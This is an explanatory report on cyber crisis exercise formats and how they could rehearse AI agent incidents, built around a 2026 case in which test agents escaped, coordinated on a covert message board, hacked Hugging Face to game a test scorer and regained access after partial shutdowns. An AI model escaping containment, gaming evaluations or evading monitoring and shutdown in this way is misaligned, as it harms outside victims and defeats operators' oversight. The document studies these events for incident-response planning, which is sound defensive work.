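# National cyber crisis exercises as templates for fast-moving AI incidents

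## What cyber crisis exercises and AI agent incidents are

A cyber crisis exercise is a rehearsal for a serious attack on computer systems. Organisers invent an attack, and the people who would handle a real one either respond as if it were happening or talk through what they would do. Afterwards, the organisers write down what went wrong. National governments have held large exercises since the mid-2000s.

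An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or using accounts. An AI agent incident is an emergency caused by those actions. In some incidents an attacker directs the agent, but in others nobody does.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October three US agencies published voluntary advice for the developers of such systems, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, which handles signals intelligence; and CISA, which looks after civilian cybersecurity. Their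 advice includes running "drills and simulations", but it names no format for them. Cyber exercises are the obvious source for one, since the summer's events were break-ins, which governments already know how to rehearse.

### Types of exercise

Planners usually arrange exercises on a scale from discussion to action, with the tabletop exercise at the discussion end. The UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) describes it as a structured discussion in a controlled, non-operational setting. A facilitator presents the opening of a scenario, such as a hospital losing access to its patient records, and asks the participants what they would do. The scenario then proceeds in turns. At each one, the facilitator hands out an inject, a message or event that advances the scenario, and asks more questions. The Academy suggests groups of five to eight people.

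A tabletop exercise is good at showing whether people agree on who is in charge, and whether the plan has gaps that become obvious when somebody asks about them. It is also cheap, which is a large part of why so many organisations choose it. But it can't show whether people can do what they say they would. If the head of IT says "we would disconnect that server", the discussion moves on, and nobody discovers that the only person with the password is on leave.

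The Academy also describes a more combative kind of discussion, the stress test, which other organisations call a wargame. Players sit in groups called cells. The blue cell has the main responsibility for the response, and a red cell plays the hazard or human adversary and answers the blue cell's moves, so what happens next depends on the players' decisions. This tests the plan against opposition, though the players still touch no real systems.

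Exercises in which people carry out procedures are a step up from discussions. The smallest is a drill, which checks one operation in one organisation against a fixed standard. For example, an AI developer might time how long its night shift takes to revoke all of a running agent's passwords and access keys. The drill would give a clear measure of the shift's speed, but it would not test whether anyone would have given the order.

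A functional exercise is wider. Staff do their own jobs in real time, using their real procedures, while the organisers simulate the events. The staff ring the numbers in the plan, send the notifications and convene the crisis meeting. This shows whether several parts of an organisation, or several organisations, can work together under pressure, and it is very good at exposing outdated contact lists. Its weakness is that the attack exists only as messages. The organisers may use an inject to tell staff that intruders have reached the payroll system, but no intruder has had to get past any defences, and even a talented defender can't keep them out unless the script allows it.

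Emergency planners rank the full-scale exercise as the highest level of exercise. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, describes it as one in which people may go to the scene with equipment and act as if the event were real. In cyber defence, the highest level is the live-fire exercise. The organisers build a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attack and defence. A Red Team carries out real attacks on the machines in the range, and a Blue Team defends them.

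Live fire is the only one of these formats that tests whether defenders can detect and remove an intruder who is actively working against them. But it runs on the organisers' network, without the forgotten servers and odd permissions of the players' own systems, and without most of the colleagues and suppliers they would depend on in a real crisis. A good result is therefore stronger evidence about the team than about the ministry or company that sent it.

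### Who does what

The players are the people who respond to the scenario. In any exercise more complex than a simple discussion, they should not know what is coming, so the planners do not normally play.

Exercise control is the staff who run the event. They send the injects, play absent parties, such as a minister's office or a software supplier, and keep the scenario on course. The UK Resilience Academy advises that they normally sit away from the players, and allows them to step in to correct or stop play that has become unrealistic. If the players miss a step that the rest of the scenario depends on, exercise control can send an extra message to prompt it. In a small tabletop exercise, one facilitator may do all of this.

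Evaluators watch the players and compare what they do with criteria the planners set in advance. Many exercises end with a short debrief before anyone leaves the room. The evaluators' findings then go into an after-action report, the organisers' written account of what the exercise showed and what should change. The Academy is relaxed about bad results because it thinks an exercise that shows a plan to be perfect has probably wasted an opportunity to test something that needed testing more.

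### Cyber Storm and Locked Shields

The main American series is Cyber Storm, which Congress required. The Department of Homeland Security held the first exercise in February 2006, and CISA, an agency within the department, now runs the series on a two-year cycle. It is for federal, state and local government and private companies, and later editions also included foreign governments. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm* page, the 2006 exercise was the first full-scale cyber exercise led by a government, and more than 115 organisations took part.

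Locked Shields is a live-fire cyber exercise for NATO members and partner countries. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) has organised it from Tallinn every year since 2010. Four nations took part in the first edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that 41 nations took part in the latest, with more than 4,000 participants in 16 teams. The participants come from the armed forces, civilian government and private companies, a CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan (*Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026).

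### What counts as a control incident

US documents from late 2026 use "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write "AI". The "SI agent" in the October guidance is an ordinary AI agent. It receives information from its surroundings and acts on its own toward a goal someone has specified. It typically consists of a generative model and software that gives the model tools, and it may contain several smaller agents working together.

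NIST, NSA and CISA define an AI control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set. Those limits may define the task or protect human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause an incident without breaking a written rule. For example, if a developer asks an agent to fix a fault on a test server, emailing strangers is outside the agent's limits even though nobody wrote that down.

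"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. The definition covers development, testing and everyday use, and it does not require an outside victim, so an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside the laboratory could qualify.

"Significant" is much looser, because the agencies give no threshold for it. They ask developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Two companies could therefore run the same drill and disagree about whether it contained an incident, which is a problem if the drill is partly for practising incident reporting.

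The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If staff found that a test environment had had an open internet connection for a week, but that the agents inside had never used it, that would be a near-miss on a plain reading. It would also make a good exercise scenario, because players would have to decide how seriously to take something that had done no harm.

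In a press release four days after Johnson's article, the NSA (2026) simplified the definition to significant agent actions that have real-world impacts and fall outside the user's intent. Its examples were agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data to systems where it should not be, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. Unlike the full definition in the guidance, this version appears to require an effect on the world. It also leaves out the exclusion for adversaries, so an agent hijacked by a criminal would seem to count. The full definition is therefore a better basis for writing scenarios.

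### Source and target

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the incident, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident is an incident that jeopardises information or an information system, or that breaks security law or policy.

The same event can be a control incident for an agent's operator and a cybersecurity incident for another company, as when the agent breaks into that company's network without instruction. But the agencies point out that a control incident may not involve hacking. An agent could make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders without permission, or move physical machinery.

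This changes who takes part in an exercise. Players in a cyber exercise normally represent victims and the authorities who help them, and they have no access to the attacker. In an exercise about a control incident, one player represents the organisation that runs the agent. That organisation may have records of what the agent did and the power to shut it down, but also commercial and legal reasons to be careful about what it admits.

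### Three cases that need different exercises

At a workshop in May, five months before the October guidance, NIST staff proposed a different way to classify incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes "AI under attack", in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Judging by NIST's bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's later report on the workshop covers the same two kinds of event.

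That division is too coarse for planning an exercise. The category of AI-induced incidents includes both criminals deliberately misusing a model and models malfunctioning with no criminal involved. An exercise about criminal misuse needs a human adversary with aims, and possibly the police, while an exercise about a malfunction needs neither. We can distinguish three cases if we also ask, as the October guidance does, whether anybody instructed the agent.

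In one kind of incident, AI agents act without instructions, as in the escapes of summer 2026. In the escapes at Google and Meta, models hacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

In another, attackers use agents. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that uses many accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists this role as a "force-multiplier" and asks what guidance responders need if AI is present only on the attacker's side. For the victim, this case is the closest to what cyber exercises already rehearse, because a hostile person is still behind the attack. The AI provider is a new participant, and it can close the accounts.

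The remaining case is an attack on an AI system. If thieves copy a company's model, the company has lost valuable data, and an ordinary cyber exercise can probably handle that with little change. Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The attacker then uses the compromised AI system to carry out a further attack. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident, but the people affected still face an AI agent incident.

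These distinctions depend on the cause, which responders may not learn until late. A company that finds an intruder in its network may have no way to tell a criminal's AI agent from a developer's runaway one. The evidence could be in the records of another firm, which may not have noticed anything yet. If an exercise's opening briefing gives the category, players don't have to work it out as they would in a real incident.

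### When a format carries over

NIST, NSA and CISA attribute what is new about these incidents mainly to agents' autonomy and advanced hacking abilities. They add that agents are nondeterministic, meaning the same agent may behave differently when given the same task again. They advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to look for ways an agent could keep a foothold in a system, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run unmonitored. Agents may also coordinate through channels their operator did not intend.

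AI agent incidents are also hard to detect. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to sift. The October guidance warns against relying on such systems alone. Many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If the number was anywhere near that high, most of those incidents began, and perhaps ended, without a response.

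A cyber exercise format carries over to AI agent incidents if it makes the players deal with the difficulties a real incident would pose, rather than just mentioning them in the scenario. For example, if a facilitator announces that an agent has copied itself to three machines, the players no longer have to find the copies. A format fails on a particular difficulty if a team could do well in the exercise without dealing with it, however realistic the rest of the exercise feels. A format can pass on one difficulty and fail on another, so the attacker, time pressure, the decision to stop and the sharing of information each need to be assessed separately.

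## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and some of its tasks were probably impossible. Many agents that got stuck tried to cheat, and they went to Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold material about the test. In the October guidance's terms, this was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

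AI companies disclosed other escapes that summer, but this one is the most useful for judging exercises because the operator, the victim and outside investigators have all published accounts. Readers can therefore compare what each company knew on a given day.

### The timeline

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the first unsanctioned message to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking for it on a server that supplied software to many agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but others found the note and left their own, turning the server into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some unauthorised internet access.

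On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version of the server. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 10 to 13 July. On the first day, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them to the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

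Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July the two companies connected their investigations. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It shut down the research model behind most of the attack in three stages, on 23, 25 and 29 July.

How long the response took depends on when OpenAI recognised the incident. On 5 July, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the server. On 19 July, an alert prompted the investigation that uncovered the rest. The table counts from both dates, in rounded days. "Attribution" is the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, and "full stop" is the shutdown of the last known copy of the research model.

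| Interval | If recognition came on 5 July | If recognition came on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Start (12 May) to recognition | 54 days | 68 days |
| Recognition to attribution (20 July) | 15 days | 1 day |
| Attribution to full stop (29 July) | 9 days | 9 days |

Neither column is quite fair. The later date makes OpenAI look quick, although its staff had known about a serious compromise for two weeks. The earlier date makes it look slower than it was, because on 5 July there was no breach at Hugging Face to attribute. OpenAI's alert came a little over eight days after the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server, early on 11 July. "Full stop" is also generous, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was a commercial product and stayed in use.

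An exercise that prepared people for an incident like this would have to reproduce at least four features of it.

### Warning signs scattered across teams

The observation in late May was the first of several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. This mistake may have been easy to make because agents are supposed to hack during a test of hacking ability.

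The responders on 5 July found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control, and they fixed the flaw that had allowed it. By then, two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the incident still did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have", which seems closer to the facts.

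To reproduce this, organisers would have to give each team one warning, on a different day and in that team's own vocabulary, without telling it about the other warnings. Reading all the warnings aloud to a single room would spare the players the hardest task, which is connecting them. Some warnings should also turn out to be harmless, because a team that knows every warning matters will never advise letting a run continue.

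OpenAI's alert of 27 June, its incident of 5 July and its alert of 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has improved its alerting so that a severe warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An exercise held on a Tuesday morning, with everyone present, leaves out the handover between the weekend shift and the people who can make large decisions.

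### Two companies investigating one event

Hugging Face found the intruder with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. Accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection at about 11 July. In a post dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face says it detected and responded to the attack "earlier this week", which suggests a day or two later.

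Hugging Face then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, but still did not know which model had attacked it or who was running that model.

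OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later it called to ask Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's responders had found among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI learned from this exchange that the two breaches were the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

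Press reports and OpenAI's first statement give different impressions of who discovered the hack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face and said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had caught the hack itself. According to Paganini (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, when the intrusion was over and the FBI already knew of it. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies", but did not specify them. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI apparently did not know about an outside victim until Hugging Face went public.

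OpenAI's technical report largely supports the press accounts. The internal alert of 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published, concerned a different attack, in which agents targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI writes that this activity played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. The accounts still conflict on the date of first contact, which OpenAI gives as 17 July and Reuters as around 20 July. Both could be right if Reuters' sources did not count a customer's enquiry. In none of these accounts did either company, or the FBI, warn OpenAI directly that its agents were the intruders.

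An exercise would need to put the two companies in separate rooms and give each half the evidence. The time they take to compare a credential or a server name would be a useful measure of performance. The exercise controllers would have to avoid helping them. The players could easily repeat the call of 17 July, in which the right two companies spoke but the caller did not suspect its own involvement. Incident reporting rules would not have solved this, since a company can't report its part in a breach before recognising it.

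### Many attackers at once

Hugging Face did not know how many attackers it had. Its later technical timeline refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length.

The better count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

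These agents shared what they learned. After one found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work and joined in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. However, some agents obstructed each other, and a few refused to participate.

The agents' aim was also hard for outsiders to work out. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A defender who assumed the intruder wanted customer records or a ransom would have guarded the wrong things.

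The investigators acknowledge that they had six days on OpenAI's premises and that OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July. They also acknowledge relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse records that were far too long to read. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company with most at stake chose both the investigators and what they saw. These problems weaken the account of the agents' motives more than the counts, since even a large error would leave hundreds of attackers. The investigators also traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most of those agents' transcripts were missing small parts.

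In an exercise, the number of agents matters less than whether they share credentials and notes. When defenders cancel one stolen credential, other attackers should already have another, and when defenders remove an attacker, a new one should be able to continue from its notes. Organisers could represent this with far fewer than 700 agents, but a single intruder working through a list of steps would be much easier to defend against. Players should also have to estimate the number of attackers from evidence so incomplete that they could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

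### A shutdown in stages

OpenAI's first attempt to stop the agents, on 5 July, closed the route that responders had found, but the agents found another soon after the tests restarted. The decision to resume the tests was therefore as important as the decision to stop, and the people who decided to resume did not have the warning from May.

The second attempt started with the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

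After the runs were stopped, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards, all in the first hours of 20 July. The cleanup needed to be thorough because, on 19 July, agents running on a different model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

Stopping the research model took longer still. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its model family and secured the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down a little-used version that the earlier sweep had missed.

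In an exercise based on this incident, a player's order to "shut it down" would have to start a new phase rather than end the scenario, as it does in a weak exercise. Exercise control could ask which copies are running, what they have left behind and who may approve a restart. A few rounds later, it could reveal a copy that nobody had listed. The player acting as operator would need an inventory with realistic gaps, because a complete list would remove the difficulty.

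OpenAI says it is now clarifying who may pause, terminate and restart such work. It expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts from its new monitoring of models' reasoning, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had that rule applied on 19 July, and had the alert reached somebody at once, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. A drill could test whether a night shift can meet the deadline.

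### What one case cannot show

The incident happened in a laboratory, during a test that encouraged hacking, with the usual safeguards reduced. The harm to Hugging Face was also fairly limited, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to such tests. A case in which an agent made unauthorised payments from inside a bank would involve different parties and leave different evidence, and there might be no gap between two companies' investigations.

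It is also hard to tell from one incident which responses worked. OpenAI and Hugging Face both credit Hugging Face's defenders with stopping the intrusion. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, and that this contributed to a sharp drop in activity. The attack may therefore have already been slowing when the defenders responded. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but this claim is also hard to assess because OpenAI made it after studying exactly what the monitoring needed to catch.

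The case was also unusually visible. The agents overloaded a server, broke into a company with a capable security team and left more than a million entries on a message board. If researchers are right that many similar escapes went unnoticed over the summer, the typical one was probably less conspicuous. Exercises based only on this incident would train people to respond to agents that are easy to notice.

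## Cyber Storm and how scripted events drive an exercise

Players in Cyber Storm, the US national cyber exercise, stay at their own desks, and each organisation learns only about its own part of the attack. An exercise based on the Hugging Face break-in would need much the same arrangement. Months ahead, Cyber Storm's planners write a script that sets out the events of the attack, who will hear about each one, and when.

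The 2024 edition is a good one to follow from start to finish because CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), explains how the planners built it. The report classes it as a functional exercise. CISA's publicity sometimes calls the series "full-scale", but "functional" is more accurate because the same publicity, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, says the exercise never touches live systems.

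### Planning and the list of events

Planning took about 18 months. In December 2022, around 100 people from government and business met online to discuss the concept, and CISA then began recruiting. About 260 people attended the next meeting, in March 2023, where lead planners helped define what their organisations wanted from the exercise. In August, the planners discussed a first version of the core scenario and started to design the attacker.

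In December 2023, about 250 people finalised the core scenario and developed the master scenario events list, which lists the exercise's events in chronological order. At a final meeting in March 2024, planners checked the events' timing, the links between industries and the actions they expected players to take. CISA also ran three seminars and three tabletop exercises during planning, partly to teach newcomers how such exercises work.

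The scenario concerned cloud services, the computing that companies rent from a provider. The provider secures the underlying infrastructure, but customers have to configure their own accounts, and many do so unsafely. A fictional group called the NS9 Snakes exploited two such weaknesses, careless software development and poor control over who could log in. Its malware, ADAMWare, could give the group full administrator access to a customer's cloud systems.

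Food and agriculture was the main affected sector, with 30 private organisations taking part. The two federal agencies responsible for the sector also took part, as did its information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), an industry body that passes warnings between its members.

### One chain of injects

The exercise ran for three days in April 2024. More than 2,200 people took part from their own workplaces, while exercise control managed it from CISA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia.

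We can follow one chain of injects through a grocery retailer. The events come from CISA and HSToday, but we invented the retailer, the wording of its messages and their order to show how the parts fit together.

Before play begins, the script has the NS9 Snakes steal a login to the retailer's cloud account with a phishing email. Nobody at the retailer is told. The first inject is a message telling the help desk that some staff are locked out of their accounts, which looks like an ordinary fault. Later messages tell the IT team that card payments are failing and the warehouse manager that deliveries are late. The retailer doesn't know that the deliveries are late because the attackers have also hit a manufacturer. Complaints about empty shelves then appear on a simulated news and social media platform, and the press office has to decide what to say.

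From here, the chain continues only if the players act. The IT team can contact the cloud provider, played by real cloud company employees. They sit in the simulation cell, the group within exercise control that represents outside parties. They can explain what the account's records show and how to regain access in an emergency, but they know little about what the retailer kept in the account. Real providers have the same limitation, which surprised many of the customers who took part.

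The retailer can also report the attack to CISA, and reports like this fed the government's part of the exercise. CISA and other agencies rated the overall incident "High" on a national severity scale. A CISA team then briefed the National Security Council's interagency Cyber Response Group. The group thought "Severe" would be more realistic because the incident was so large, and recommended setting up a special group to coordinate the federal response. The exercise ended before players could see that special group at work. An incident that starts at a help desk takes a while to reach the White House, so a three-day exercise is most likely to cut short the most senior decisions.

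Some organisations still hadn't discovered by the end of the exercise that they had a cloud incident, and the cloud companies received considerably fewer enquiries than planners had expected. CISA suggests that organisations are slow to contact their providers, but also that many had enough expertise of their own. The exercise doesn't show which explanation is right.

CISA evaluated the exercise using observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefs and a later after-action meeting, and published its report in September 2024. These methods are good for establishing who called whom but weaker at explaining why something didn't happen. For example, players who reported incidents received no follow-up, which CISA treats as a lesson about how the government handles reports. But a shortage of resources had limited the FBI's part in the exercise, so the lack of follow-up may partly reflect how the exercise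 was run.

### Twenty years of editions

Cyber Storm has more than quadrupled in size since 2006. The table combines CISA's page on the early editions, its 2020 and 2022 press releases, the later after-action reports, including CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), and HSToday. CISA counted different things in different years, so the early rows are only roughly comparable.

| Edition | Date | Scale | Focus |
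|---|---|---|---|
| I | February 2006 | 500 participants, over 115 organisations | IT, communications, energy, air transport |
| II | March 2008 | Over 40 companies, 9 states, 5 countries | Chemicals, IT, communications, rail and pipelines |
| III | September 2010 | 60 companies, 11 states, 13 countries | A new national plan for cyber incidents |
| IV | Several dates before 2016 | Over 1,250 participants in 15 smaller exercises | State, federal and international response |
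| V | March 2016 | Over 1,200 players, over 100 organisations | Healthcare and retail |
| VI | Spring 2018 (as scheduled) | – | Manufacturing and transport |
| VII | August 2020 | About 2,000 participants, about 210 organisations | Core infrastructure of the internet |
| VIII | March 2022 | Over 2,000 participants, about 200 organisations | Industrial control systems and office networks |
| IX | April 2024 | Over 2,200 participants, over 200 organisations | Cloud configurations, food and agriculture |
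| X | Autumn 2026 (as planned) | 2,000 participants | – |

CISA planned to hold a tenth Cyber Storm "this fall", according to an agency article that Targeted News Service dates to 13 August 2026. By early December, news coverage had not reported that CISA had held, postponed or cancelled the exercise. The article lists "AI risks" among the new threats to infrastructure, alongside geopolitical activity and compromised network equipment, but that is very little evidence on whether the scenario includes an AI agent.

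Even if it does, the agent may not resemble the ones that escaped over the summer. In the previous cycle, planners finalised the core scenario four months before the exercise. On the same timetable, they would have finished the 2026 scenario between late spring and late summer, when companies were still disclosing what their agents had done.

### What a script does well

A script lets about 200 organisations share one crisis without all facing the same attack. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2021), each organisation chose from eight "vignettes", which differed in how the attackers got in and what damage they did. A bank and a water company could therefore both have a useful exercise, while the government still had one national incident to manage.

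Playing from real workplaces also reveals problems that a meeting room would hide. In 2024, some organisations found that their main way of communicating had stopped working and that they had no backup on record. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) similarly notes that the rosters agencies use to recall staff may be out of date. An exercise can find these problems without a clever attacker, because they don't depend on what the attacker does.

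The script doesn't dictate everything that players produce. During the 2022 exercise, seven agencies from five countries wrote and issued a joint security advisory, a first for Cyber Storm. British and Canadian players also shared more information about a fictional company that operated in both countries, which CISA credits partly to the two countries' work on the scenario and injects beforehand. This is a benefit of planning together, but it may also make the results look better than they would in a sudden crisis, when organisations won't have spent months preparing with each other.

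### Does the attacker adapt?

Scripted events drive Cyber Storm, but CISA's reports can give the impression that it simulates an adaptive attacker. In the 2024 report, some organisations had no applications open to the internet, so the attackers "modified the code" and got in through phishing emails or infected websites. A reader might conclude that the attackers found a way around a defence during play.

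It is much more likely that the planners knew which organisations lacked these applications and scripted a different way into their networks. CISA's report on the 2022 exercise uses almost the same sentence about a different attacker with different malicious software. Changing the tactics seems to be a standard way of fitting one story to many networks. The 2020 exercise also had a "ground truth", in which two state-level adversaries shared tools with criminal groups. Players could differ in how much of this story they discovered, but there is no indication that they could change it.

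The parts of Cyber Storm that respond to players are mostly outside the attack itself. Exercise control updates the simulated media during play, and the simulation cell answers questions. The cell can also improvise the attacker's moves, but this is difficult.

Suppose our retailer cancels every cloud login on the first morning, hours before its card payments are scripted to fail. Exercise control could drop the payment failure, which would reward a good decision but leave the retailer with little to do for two days. It could send the message anyway, but the retailer would learn that its decision made no difference. Or it could invent a second way in that the attackers had kept in reserve. This would feel the most like facing a real opponent, but somebody would have to improvise it without contradicting what the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the other participants had already heard.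 Exercise control therefore has less freedom to let one organisation change the story when many others share it.

Cyber Storm's attacker is therefore varied, but it adapts only when exercise control improvises. That may be enough for the exercise's four objectives in 2024, which were about response and collaboration, roles, information sharing, and policy. Players can make progress on all of them without outwitting anybody. But West and Gologorsky argue that leaders need to know how their people will perform when an attacker uses unexpected techniques, and a fixed list of events is poor evidence of that. Smaller exercises can have people play the attacker, as company employees did in the two-day event described in Axios' *Major companies put U.S. cyber defenses to the test in simulated attack* (2024).

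### An AI agent incident in the Cyber Storm format

An exercise in this format could simulate an incident in which an AI developer tests whether its agents can plan food deliveries, using data copied from a logistics company. The agents find a working login in the copied data and use it to enter the company's live systems, because up-to-date data will improve their scores. While experimenting, they change real delivery schedules. Nobody told them to do this. The first to notice are food companies that have never dealt with the developer.

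The developer would need at least three groups of players: the researchers running the test, the security team and the executives who can stop the test. The logistics company and several food companies would play the victims, and the food industry's ISAC, CISA and the FBI would play themselves. A second AI developer should take part too, running similar tests but with no role in the incident. Otherwise, as soon as anyone suspected an AI agent, everyone would know whose it was.

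The cloud provider should be a full player this time, not part of the simulation cell. If it hosts both the developer and the logistics company, it may be the first to see a connection between them, and it would have to decide how much to tell one customer about another.

The injects could reveal the incident piece by piece, with an innocent explanation available for most of them:

| Time | Recipient | Message | Innocent explanation |
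|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Food distributor | Two lorries went to the wrong warehouse | A clerk's mistake |
| Day 1, 10:30 | Developer's researchers | Test scores rose sharply overnight | The agents have improved |
| Day 1, 14:00 | Cloud provider | One customer's account is contacting another's systems constantly | The two are business partners |
| Day 1, 16:00 | Grocery retailer | A supplier logged in from an unfamiliar country | An employee is travelling, which is true |
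| Day 2, 09:00 | Logistics company | Someone created an administrator account overnight | A colleague forgot to mention it |
| Day 2, 11:00 | Retailer's press office | A reporter asks whether hackers emptied the shelves | It is only a rumour |
| Day 2, 15:00 | Both AI developers | A government advisory lists a server address used in the break-in | Someone else rented that server |
| Day 3, 09:00 | Developer's security team | A contractor's account is still running the agents | It is a separate test |

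The last two messages should depend on what the players do. The advisory can list the address only if the logistics company finds and reports it and the government players then decide to publish it. The message about the contractor makes sense only after the developer has ordered a shutdown. If the developer misses its warnings, as some organisations missed theirs in 2024, exercise control should wait at least a day before prompting it, and evaluators should record that it needed the prompt.

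The developer may not want to discuss its models in front of 200 other organisations. Cyber Storm dealt with a similar problem in 2022, when intelligence agencies ran a classified companion exercise called ICE STORM, whose players passed unclassified information to the main exercise. An AI developer's technical staff could play in a similar closed exercise and decide under time pressure what to release to the victims.

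An AI exercise would need to change two of Cyber Storm's practices. Cyber Storm lets organisations choose their own scenario, but an AI developer might choose to be the victim of a theft rather than the source of a break-in. It also settles the attacker's behaviour too early for this purpose. Planners could fix the participants and reporting routes a year ahead, but leave the details of what the AI agents do until the final weeks.

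The fixed attacker is a harder problem. Exercise control could keep a running list of the logins the agents hold, the machines they control and the copies still running. When players cancel a login or shut down a machine, exercise control would take it off the list, and the agents' next move would have to use something still on it. If the list were empty, the players would have won, even on the first day. This would take a lot of staff, so it might only be practical for the developer, the logistics company and the cloud provider. The food companies could stay on the fixed script, since deliveries would plausibly stay disrupted for a day or two after the agents had gone.

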